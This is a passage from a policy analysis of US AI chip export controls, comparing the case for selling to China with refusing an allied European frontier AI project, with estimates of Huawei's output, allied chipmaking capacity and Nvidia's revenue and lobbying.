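No supplier outside Washington's control can fill an order for 3 million Blackwell-class chips, so a French project without American chips would have to wait for a new supplier, or its governments would have to create one. China has faced the same problem since October 2022, and its experience is the best evidence of what a refused buyer can do. It also explains why the United States might sell AI chips to China, its main rival, while refusing them to its allies, a strange possibility that Leicht raises.

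### The argument for selling to China

Supporters of sales to China think a ban encourages indigenisation, the replacement of imported chips with a country's own. A Chinese lab that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Huawei then has more money to invest, and its customers' engineers find faults in its chips and software. After some years, they argue, China no longer needs American chips, and the United States has lost the sales and the ability to threaten to stop them.

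Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the commercial version of this argument, that strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to improving Chinese chips. Its example is the Chinese developer Zhipu, whose GLM-5 model relies entirely on domestic chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Chinese companies adapt to shortages. DeepSeek built very good models cheaply by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data, and in 2023 Huawei surprised American officials with the Mate 60 Pro, an advanced phone that the controls should have prevented.

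Brookings accepts that a blockade could make sense if superintelligence were close, because a delay of a few years might then decide the race. In February 2026 it argued that AI progress had levelled off. That claim is out of date, because by June Anthropic's newest models could hack well enough to prompt the US order against them.

The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because selling chips strengthens Chinese AI now, while refusing to sell them may strengthen Chinese chipmaking later. People who expect the next three years to be decisive will be less concerned about which chips Huawei can make in 2032.

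David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, rejects the whole argument in his testimony to a Senate committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026). He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and other industries without comparable American controls, and that its government wanted self-reliance long before 2022. He argues that selling chips to China would not stop it from building its own chip industry and would in effect subsidise that industry.

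Beijing's response to the H200 offer supports him. The Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would license these chips, but by April none had arrived. Feith thought the American licence terms might be partly responsible, along with Chinese officials who wanted labs to rely on Huawei. Brookings also reported that China approved some imports on terms designed to protect its push for self-reliance. If Beijing wants its labs to use Chinese chips anyway, American sales will not preserve much influence over them.

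### Why allies might fare worse than China

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a US government willing to sell chips to China might still refuse to sell them to Europe. If the United States refused to supply Europeans, they would not be making their own chips in five years: "they're just not going to have any chips". Refusing them would therefore carry less geopolitical risk than refusing China. Supplying them would also be riskier than supplying China, because the European project would have announced that it wanted to match the best American models.

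He is predicting what Washington would do, not recommending it. His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. If the United States refuses chips to a country that can build a chip industry, that industry grows faster, and American companies and officials lose sales and influence.
2. China can build such an industry.
3. European countries cannot do so within five years.
4. Refusing them therefore avoids an important cost of refusing China.
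5. An allied project that reached frontier parity would endanger the United States.
6. Washington may therefore refuse the allied project even while it sells to China.

The first four steps remove one reason for selling chips to allies, but they give no reason to refuse a sale. Iceland could not build a chip industry either, and that doesn't justify cutting off its supply. A refusal would still cost American companies a very large order and anger friendly governments. Washington would gain something from refusing only if the project were dangerous.

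That claim applies at least as strongly to China. Chinese labs also want frontier models, and China is a military rival, while France is a treaty ally. To sell to China and refuse France, American officials would need to believe both that a stronger Chinese chip industry would hurt the United States more than Chinese labs with American chips would, and that a French frontier model would do more harm than the lost sales and goodwill. Someone could consistently believe both, but Europe's lack of a chip industry is not enough to justify them.

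Europe's weakness in making AI chips makes a refusal more effective. A refused allied project might have to stop altogether, whereas a Chinese lab can buy some Huawei chips and carry on. If American officials already wanted to stop both, refusing the ally would achieve more.

But an ally that cannot make its own chips is also safer to sell to, because data centres need new chips every few years and it would have to keep buying them. Washington could supply the first million chips, see how the project developed and then decide about the rest. Leicht thinks this approach has a limit, because many Americans may not take the project seriously at first, and once its clusters are running and it is going well, it may be too late to stop it.

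### Older chips for China

The January 2026 rule opens only older chips such as the H200 to China, while an allied project would want Blackwells or their successors. If Washington refused an ally the newer chips while selling H200s to China, it would be treating the two buyers less differently than it seems.

Large numbers of older chips can still provide substantial computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, 3 million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would provide as much computing power as about 1.3 million B200s, or 44% of what Leicht's project needs.

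The January rule's cap would hardly allow that many, because American customers would need to have received 6 million H200s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 4.5 million AI chips of all types worldwide in 2025. So the reply that China gets only older chips is fairly strong as long as Washington keeps the limit.

American officials could also offer an ally the same compromise. A French project restricted to H200s would need about 6.8 million of them to match 3 million B200s, and it would need more buildings and electricity. It might still become a good fast follower, so officials could keep it behind without refusing all sales.

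As of December 2026, the law favours allies much more clearly than Leicht's prediction suggests. French companies can buy Blackwells without a licence, and China cannot get them. Feith wants the United States to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners" while denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, though he does not discuss an ally that seeks frontier parity. For Leicht's prediction to come true, Washington would have to start refusing the allied project. The January rule already allows some sales to China, so Washington would not have to loosen anything there.

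### What Huawei can make

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises the most detailed public estimate of Chinese chipmaking, a longer report by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the share would reach only 6%. The Institute for Progress, whose estimate Feith cites, put Huawei at 1–2% of American production.

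At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need almost eight years to make as much computing power as Leicht's project requires.

Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the arithmetic performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI thought the price might make up for some of this gap. It assumed a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips moved the same amount of data per second per dollar, but the B300 did 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

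The Chinese chip has since become much more expensive. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, puts the 950DT above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) after a 20–50% increase in two months. At that price, the B300 does about six times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and moves almost twice as much data per dollar.

The main cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory chips stacked next to the processor to supply it with data quickly. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei copes:

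| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. A third use foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that should run out in 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimate is highly speculative.

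The table also shows that Huawei has adapted. In December 2025, AI Frontiers reported analysts' forecasts that Huawei's production would fall in 2026 unless it found new imports of HBM. But Epoch AI expects production to almost double, mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. The chip is meant for the stage when a model reads the user's prompt, where memory speed matters less.

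Huawei will probably still need foreign memory for its best chips. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some to find the memory themselves. One smuggler reportedly attaches Korean memory to nearly worthless processors, because the US rules for such a package depend on its processor. Workshops in China then melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. A broker said the price of one HBM unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, so it is better evidence of the shortage than of how much memory reaches China.

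Huawei is also working on its own memory. It plans to present an HBM design with data connections twice as dense as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A Chinese factory would still have to make the new memory in large numbers.

### China in 2030

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease and Huawei's weaker processors to become the larger problem. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, it would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, would raise that to only about 11%. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

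Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, a technique that stacks layers of processor circuits on top of one another. The company has already used it in a phone chip and plans to bring it to its Ascend AI chips in 2030. AI chips are much larger and hotter than phone chips, so they are harder to stack without defects. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China's memory makers devote 18 times as much factory capacity to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but about two to three times the total Leicht's project needs.

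Huawei can therefore stay far behind Nvidia and still make enough chips for a frontier-sized cluster. This supports the Chinese half of Leicht's comparison. Five years after a refusal, Chinese labs would probably have large numbers of domestic chips, though American labs would have many more and much better ones.

For now, the gap is also visible in data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia to estimate its power capacity, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that it held about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's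 site in Tennessee.

Horinger alone has roughly as much computing power as all the known large clusters in the United States' G7 allies had together in October 2025.

### DeepSeek moves to Huawei

A chip is useful to an AI developer only if its software works well. Huawei released its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software in 2018, and Epoch AI still considers it far less mature than CUDA. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on its Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

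DeepSeek has made more progress in running finished models on Huawei's chips than in training new ones, which is harder. In December 2026 it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that Huawei supplies the hardware and DeepSeek makes it useful for large models. They think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They also consider Huawei's software already mature, a more favourable judgement than Epoch AI's.

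Other Chinese companies, including Zhipu and the delivery company Meituan, say they have already trained large models on domestic chips. Meituan says it used 50,000 of them to train a model with a trillion parameters, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. DeepSeek's failed run therefore does not show that Ascend chips cannot train large models. But developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it, which suggests the Chinese chips remain harder to use.

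### How much of this is due to the controls?

The controls send Huawei customers but also hold it back, mainly through restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of those machines until after 2030.

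A ban on finished chips has a different effect, because it leaves Chinese labs with Huawei as the main alternative. At the moment this probably adds little to Huawei's output. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, and it has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand is too high, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. More orders would not increase production, because there is not enough memory to put in the chips. For the same reason, selling H200s to China would do little to slow Huawei's production in the near term.

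The effect on software may be larger. Because DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power elsewhere, it has a reason to spend its engineers' time improving software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and each improvement makes the chips more attractive to other labs. Higher prices may also give Huawei more money to invest. These gains should matter most towards the end of the decade, once memory is less scarce and Huawei has to compete for customers, so the argument for selling to China is mainly about the 2030s.

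Feith argues convincingly that controls on chipmaking machines have slowed China down, but less convincingly that controls don't also encourage it to make its own chips. Beijing would have supported Huawei anyway, but Chinese labs would probably have contributed less to that effort without a shortage of Nvidia chips.

China never faced a complete refusal, so it is also hard to say what it would have built after one. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI reports that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, and that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign HBM before the ban. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 had processors from Taiwan and memory from South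 Korea. Huawei's total output is therefore weaker evidence of what China's own factories can make than it seems.

### What allied factories could make by 2030

Leicht's prediction is about Europe, but an allied project could also include Japan or South Korea, and the three have very different chip industries. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement of what each could make on its own if the United States refused to sell AI chips to the project but did not interfere with allied factories.

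| Place | Main strengths | Main gaps | Likely AI chips by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | ASML's lithography machines; bonding machines from Besi and EV Group; processor designs from SiPearl | No European company makes leading-edge processors or HBM | Almost none at the frontier |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment from Tokyo Electron and DISCO; AI chip designs from Preferred Networks | No Japanese company has mass-produced leading-edge processors, and none makes HBM | Small numbers, if its new factory succeeds |
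| South Korea | Samsung's advanced factories; HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix; AI chip designs from start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI | No widely used chip or software for training large models | Possibly large numbers, but weaker than Nvidia's |

Europe's ASML builds machines that can make much better processors than Huawei's chipmaker, SMIC, can, but no European company runs a factory that uses them to make leading-edge processors. SiPearl designs processors for supercomputers and would need a foreign factory to make an AI chip. Leicht is probably right that Europe, working alone, would still have almost no frontier AI chips of its own in five years.

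Japan's best hope is Rapidus, a government-backed company founded in 2022 to make leading-edge chips. It plans to start mass production in 2027. Even if it does, a new factory usually takes time to reduce defects and increase output, and the project would still need memory chips from elsewhere.

The prediction looks weakest for South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that Chinese smugglers melt off worthless processors, and Feith lists Samsung with TSMC among the leading-edge manufacturers. A coalition of Europe and South Korea would therefore have lithography machines, chip factories and memory. Leicht himself writes in *The Moonshot* that determined governments plausibly have enough energy, talent, money and "perhaps even semiconductors" to reach the frontier.

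But having the right companies doesn't guarantee 3 million chips. If a new allied designer matched Huawei's 2026 output by 2030, a year's production would be about 13% of what Leicht's project needs. Huawei took years to reach that output and had a large home market. Samsung's better factories might allow a faster start, but the software would remain a problem. Huawei has been developing its own for eight years, and DeepSeek still failed to complete a training run with it.

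The allied project also has less time. Even a successful Korean chip in 2030 would come too late for a project that started in 2027 and hoped to deploy a frontier model within about two years. The project could try to use fewer chips, as DeepSeek did, but it would then probably remain a little behind the leading developers.

The United States could also restrict the factories, because the foreign direct product rule covers them. If BIS required a licence for the project, Samsung would need permission to make the project's chips, even if a French company had designed them. To operate without American technology, a factory would have to replace its equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Japanese and European companies make some substitutes, but no advanced factory runs without American tools.

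In this respect an ally might be worse off than China. Chinese companies have smuggled chips and used intermediaries to get around American law. A democratic government doing the same would have to break its main ally's rules, and it could hardly hide 3 million chips. By the middle estimate, all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 would supply about a tenth of what the project needs.

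### Chips from Google, AMD or Huawei

Google and AMD, like Nvidia, are American companies that design powerful AI chips. Google links as many as 9,216 of its own processors in a single system, and AMD competes directly with Nvidia. Either could supply an allied project if Nvidia had no chips to spare or charged too much. But a refusal from Washington would cover their chips too, since the controls apply to every brand. Google also develops frontier models, so it might not want to equip a competitor even if the government allowed it.

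Buying from Huawei would avoid the need for American permission, but Huawei has decided to shelve sales abroad, so a purchase is unlikely for several years. Filling the project's entire order would take Huawei almost eight years at its 2026 rate of production. Relying on Huawei would also make the project dependent on China, when its purpose is to free allies from American decisions.

### What Britain did when it was refused the bomb

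Britain's nuclear weapons program is a useful comparison. After the United States denied Britain access to the bomb, Britain was determined to have one, so it built its own and tested it in 1952. The refusal made the work slower and more expensive, but Britain's success gave the United States a reason to cooperate, and in 1958 the two countries agreed to share nuclear weapons information again.

AI chips are harder to replace in at least one way. Britain already had scientists who had worked on the bomb, and it needed only a small number of weapons. An allied project would need millions of chips, and new ones every few years, so it would need several companies' factories and machines as well as the know-how.

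Still, the British case shows why five years may be too short to judge what the United States would lose by refusing. An allied chip industry that began in 2027 might not help the first frontier project but could still take customers from Nvidia in the 2030s. Leicht doubts that South Korea would join, but the risk to the United States would be greatest if it did, because it already has the advanced factories and memory that China is still trying to build.

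## What Nvidia gains from allied buyers

If the US refused to allow the sale, Nvidia would lose one of its largest orders, and Leicht thinks this is the best protection an allied project would have in Washington. In his view, the main unofficial reason for allowing chip sales to China is that "Nvidia likes money and a diverse pool of buyers". The same reason applies to allies, so Nvidia might persuade the government not to sabotage a project it liked. Nvidia would have to want the order enough to lobby for it and have enough influence to succeed.

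### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. The company kept about 75% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so each additional chip sold at today's prices is very profitable.

More than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the world's largest cloud and internet services, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. All four also design their own AI chips, so Nvidia's biggest customers are also the companies most able to replace it. Google trains its frontier models on its own processors, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's.

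The table shows how much Nvidia depends on allied buyers. The October figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) and the rest from Nvidia.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other data-centre buyers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 48% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
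| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Nvidia's sales to the other buyers, who include governments, smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses, almost tripled in a year. In August 2026 Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that these buyers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business (Fortune, 2026). Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said that a single lab had driven the building boom a year earlier, but "today, we have a golden age of new AI labs" (Nvidia, 2026).

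Nvidia depends more on the hyperscalers than the table shows, because some of the smaller cloud companies rent much of their computing power to Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI. A government-backed project that trained its own models would be a more independent customer.

Nvidia's accounts also show that a few direct customers provide much of its revenue. In the first half of the financial year, from late January to late July 2026, three customers that Nvidia does not name provided 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, or about $78 billion in all. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that builds servers for several cloud companies, so these percentages don't show who ends up using the chips.

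For the same reason, the regional figures are a poor guide to how much allies buy. Nvidia sorts its sales by where the direct customer is headquartered. In the quarter to July, customers headquartered in the United States accounted for 62% of revenue, Taiwan for 28%, and China and Hong Kong for 8%. The rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf, accounted for $1.3 billion, or 1%. Those places receive many more chips than this share suggests, but buyers there mostly get them through Taiwanese server makers or American companies.

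Nvidia does not report revenue from national AI programmes separately. In August 2025 Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, expected this revenue to exceed $20 billion in the financial year to January 2026, more than double the previous year's amount. That would have been about 9% of the year's total revenue of $216 billion. The category can include chips that a private company buys for a data centre with government support.

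### What the project's order would be worth

At the price Mistral paid, 3 million Blackwell-class chips would cost about $180 billion, or $45 billion a year if the project bought them evenly over four years. The table compares a year's purchases with Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's output and with revenue figures based on Nvidia's forecasts.

| Measure | Project, per year | Nvidia | Project's share |
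|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, 2026 | 750,000 | 5.9 million | 13% |
| Processing power in H100s, 2026 | 1.7 million | 23 million | 7% |
| Processing power in H100s, 2028 | 1.7 million | About 100 million | Under 2% |
| Revenue, year to January 2027 | $45 billion | About $424 billion | 11% |
| Revenue, year to January 2028 | $45 billion | About $740 billion | 6% |

The share is lower when measured by processing power than by number of chips because Nvidia's average chip in 2026 is more powerful than a B200. The last row assumes that revenue grows by 75%, as Kress forecast in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If Nvidia keeps growing this fast, a fixed order for 3 million chips will soon matter much less to it.

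The project also aims to deploy a frontier model about two years after launch, so it would probably take most of its chips early. If it received them all over two years, its share of Nvidia's 2026 output, measured by processing power, would double to about 15%.

In early 2026, the project would have been one of Nvidia's biggest customers. The third-largest direct customer was then buying at a rate of about $46 billion a year, almost exactly what the project would spend. But some of the project's purchases would replace other Nvidia sales. If EU governments put their gigafactory money into the project, for example, Nvidia would lose some of the 700,000 chip sales it might otherwise have made to the gigafactories.

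### When chips are scarce

Nvidia gains $45 billion a year from the project only if it can make additional chips. In November 2025 Huang said "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). If Nvidia has already sold everything it can make, the project's chips would otherwise go to companies like Microsoft or Meta, which would also pay for them. In that case, if the project paid 10% more than an American cloud company, Nvidia would gain only about $4 billion a year, or 1% of its current revenue.

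Nvidia would still gain a large customer that has no competitive chip of its own and is very unlikely to develop one before 2030. That would weaken the hyperscalers' bargaining position. But a cloud company that had to wait because its chips went to France would have another reason to invest in its own designs.

Whether the project displaced American buyers would also depend on what was scarce. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call with investors lists electricity, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints. A shortage of memory would force Nvidia to choose between customers. But if American companies had ordered chips and lacked the electricity to run them, a project with French nuclear power and government money would add to Nvidia's sales. Huang told investors in 2024 that Nvidia tried not to send chips to data centres that weren't ready for them, so a project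 whose buildings were late could lose its place in the queue.

Early orders from a coalition of governments would also help Nvidia. With a four-year contract partly paid in advance, it could reserve more memory and factory space before it had to deliver. Customers already paid Nvidia $15.6 billion in advance in the first half of the financial year. Its own commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity had reached $119 billion by April 2026 and $279 billion by July, mostly for memory and production facilities. By October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. As of July, the commitments for the financial years 2028 and 2029 came to almost $90 billion a year.

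Nvidia has already taken on financial risk to secure a customer of this size. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI equipment exclusively, with limited exceptions. The site is similar in scale to the allied project. Its leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts for computing equipment, before cooling and other overheads, and Leicht expects the allied project to total 5 to 6 gigawatts. Nvidia has also promised up to $36 billion to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies if they can't find enough other customers. An allied project could offer Nvidia a similar exclusive contract without requiring it to take that risk, because governments would back the payments.

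The Ohio agreement also gives Nvidia a reason to be careful, because Nvidia might have to pay part of OpenAI's rent if an allied model took so many customers from OpenAI that it could not pay. The guarantees start only as each phase of the site opens, from the financial year 2029, and they end if OpenAI's credit rating becomes good enough. Nvidia also owned $48 billion of shares in private companies in July 2026, up from $4 billion a year earlier, and had committed to invest more in AI model makers. It has invested in Mistral as well as in American labs, but its American stakes are much larger.

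Nvidia would probably welcome the order, but when chips are short it would gain more from supplying the project slowly than from moving it ahead of other customers. Slow supply would hurt the project's chances, which depend on getting its first large clusters quickly.

### What Nvidia has won in Washington

Nvidia has lobbied hard against limits on its foreign sales. When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, the company called it "misguided" and said it would damage innovation and economic growth worldwide. The Trump administration stopped the rule before companies had to comply with it. But Nvidia was one of many opponents, and the new administration had its own reasons to reject a Biden rule.

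The China sales are a better test because Nvidia had more at stake there than almost anyone else. It had designed the H20, a weakened Hopper chip, to comply with the rules. In April 2025 the US government suddenly required a licence to export it to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Huang met Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales.

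Nvidia got permission to sell the H20 to China, but sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift. Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, as quoted in Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. Nearly a year later, Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 still assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer.

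| Issue | What suited Nvidia | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | No caps or worldwide licences | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| H20 sales to China | Sales without a licence | Blocked in April 2025, then allowed for a share of revenue |
| H200 sales to China | Permission to sell | Case-by-case licences from January 2026, with many conditions |
| Blackwell sales to China | Permission to sell | Presumption of denial |
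| March 2026 draft | No worldwide licences | Withdrawn eight days after it became public |
| November 2026 rule | Open sales in Southeast Asia and Brazil | New licence requirements in five countries |

Nvidia's role in the withdrawal of the March 2026 draft is unclear. The company benefited from the withdrawal because the draft would have slowed sales to almost every foreign customer, but a former official thought the cause was probably a disagreement inside the administration. The episode suggests that a rule covering allies meets strong resistance when it affects nearly all of Nvidia's foreign sales. A licence requirement for one French project would affect far fewer people and attract fewer opponents.

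The November 2026 rule went against Nvidia's interests by exempting companies with American headquarters, which favours the big American cloud companies over the smaller customers that Nvidia has been trying to win. If Microsoft rather than a local firm runs a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia may sell the same number of chips but become more dependent on Microsoft.

For an allied project, the refusal to allow Blackwell sales to China is a more worrying precedent than the H20. Huang said publicly that he hoped to sell Blackwell chips there, but officials who saw a security danger prevailed. Leicht expects a similar objection if the allied project starts to succeed and American intelligence agencies worry about the spread of advanced AI. Nvidia could reply that France, unlike China, is an ally. But it couldn't use its most frequent argument for Chinese sales, that a refused customer will turn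 to Huawei and build up a rival to America.

Nvidia also has less financial reason to fight for the project than it had to fight for sales to China. Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, similar to the $45 billion a year the project would spend. But the H20 was part of the older Hopper generation, and sales of all Hopper chips had fallen to about $2 billion a quarter by October 2025, according to VectorShift. Selling H20s to China would have taken little supply from American customers, who wanted Blackwells. An allied project would compete with the hyperscalers for the same chips.

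Even a successful lobbying campaign could take too long. About four months passed between the H20 licence requirement and the first licences. At Leicht's rate for delays, a four-month interruption would add more than $65 billion to an allied project's cost. Nvidia can sell its chips to other buyers during a dispute in Washington, but the project would have no chips to train on.

### Tracking chips, and a new chief executive

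Nvidia has also become more willing to accept checks on how customers use its chips. In August 2025 it publicly opposed building "kill switches" or hidden access into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Later that year it developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Schilling's *KI-Chip-Exporte* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia called for tighter control over where its chips are installed and who uses them through the cloud.

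This position makes commercial sense because smuggling scandals such as the one at Megaspeed give Washington a reason to restrict whole countries, and Nvidia would rather identify the dishonest buyers and keep selling to everyone else. An allied project could accept location checks fairly easily, since it has no reason to move its chips to China. But a tracking system could give American officials an accurate count of the project's chips, which would help them limit the project's size if they later decided to.

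The company's influence has depended heavily on Huang, who had unusually direct access to Trump. Wheatley reported that Huang resigned in November 2026, days after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman facing allegations of spying for China. Kress became interim chief executive, and the board's chairman said it did not intend to bring Huang back. The circumstances could make officials in Washington less receptive to Nvidia's case for selling to China. They should matter less for sales to France, but the project would lose an advocate who could take its case directly to the president.

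Nvidia's size, its place in the American economy and its interest in foreign sales haven't changed. A new chief executive may also build good relations with the White House. But the H20 reversal followed a personal meeting, so the company may not be able to repeat it under someone else.

### American labs and cloud companies want the same chips

American AI labs have reason to oppose an allied project because they compete with it for chips now and would compete with its model later. Leicht thinks Nvidia has much more influence on the Trump administration than Anthropic does, but Anthropic would not be the only opponent. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have great wealth and influence, and they buy far more chips than any ally.

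Their public requests so far have been mild towards allies. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the government to strengthen the Diffusion Rule by lowering the number of chips that middle-tier countries could buy without a licence, and to spend more on enforcement. It also wanted countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements with Washington. Nvidia responded by accusing Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Anthropic has been much harsher about China. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling H200s there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

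In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI also proposed keeping a three-tier system. It wanted the top tier to include more countries, provided they committed to "democratic AI" and took steps to keep chips and models from China. France and Japan would have qualified easily. OpenAI sells data-centre projects and models to allied governments, so it has reason to support chip exports to them as long as its models run on the chips.

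Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked Washington to stop close allies from buying chips. But both made their proposals when no ally had a serious plan to match them, and they could change their minds if they faced a $500 billion competitor. Anthropic could oppose such a competitor without contradicting its past position by asking for strict security standards at very large clusters. Open opposition would be more awkward for OpenAI while it was trying to win contracts from the same governments.

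The cloud companies have mixed interests too. Microsoft criticised the Diffusion Rule in February 2025 because its caps limited data centres in countries such as Poland and Switzerland, where Microsoft wanted to sell cloud services. It therefore prefers open exports when it will own the data centre. An allied project running its own clusters would compete with Microsoft for chips and take its computing work off Microsoft's cloud, although it could rent computing power from Microsoft while building the clusters.

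### Giving American buyers first call

In 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Microsoft and Anthropic publicly supported it, and Amazon reportedly did so in private talks with Senate staff.

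Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the measure would restrict competition worldwide. The first claim was hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that cloud GPUs were sold out. Negotiators still left the measure out of the final defence bill in December 2025, within days of Trump's announcement that he would allow H200 sales to China.

A month later, the administration adopted a version of the main requirement in the bill Nvidia had defeated. Its January 2026 rule makes exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders. Neither the bill nor the rule gave American buyers priority over French or Japanese ones.

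Extending the January conditions to allies would be a simple way to hold back an allied project without openly refusing it. The cap, which limits China to half as many chips of a given model as American customers have received, might not restrict the project. If American customers had received 6 million, the project could still buy all 3 million it needed. The certification would be much stricter, because as long as American customers wanted every chip Nvidia could make, any large delivery to the project would delay one of their orders. The project would have to wait until those customers had enough.

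Nvidia would have a strong reason to oppose such a rule if it covered all allied buyers, because much of Nvidia's business outside the hyperscalers would be at risk. If the rule applied only to clusters large enough to train a frontier model, Nvidia could keep most of its European customers and sell the chips the project would have bought to American companies instead. In a sold-out market, it would lose almost no revenue, though it would lose a useful counterweight to the hyperscalers.

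## Would an allied frontier project endanger the US?

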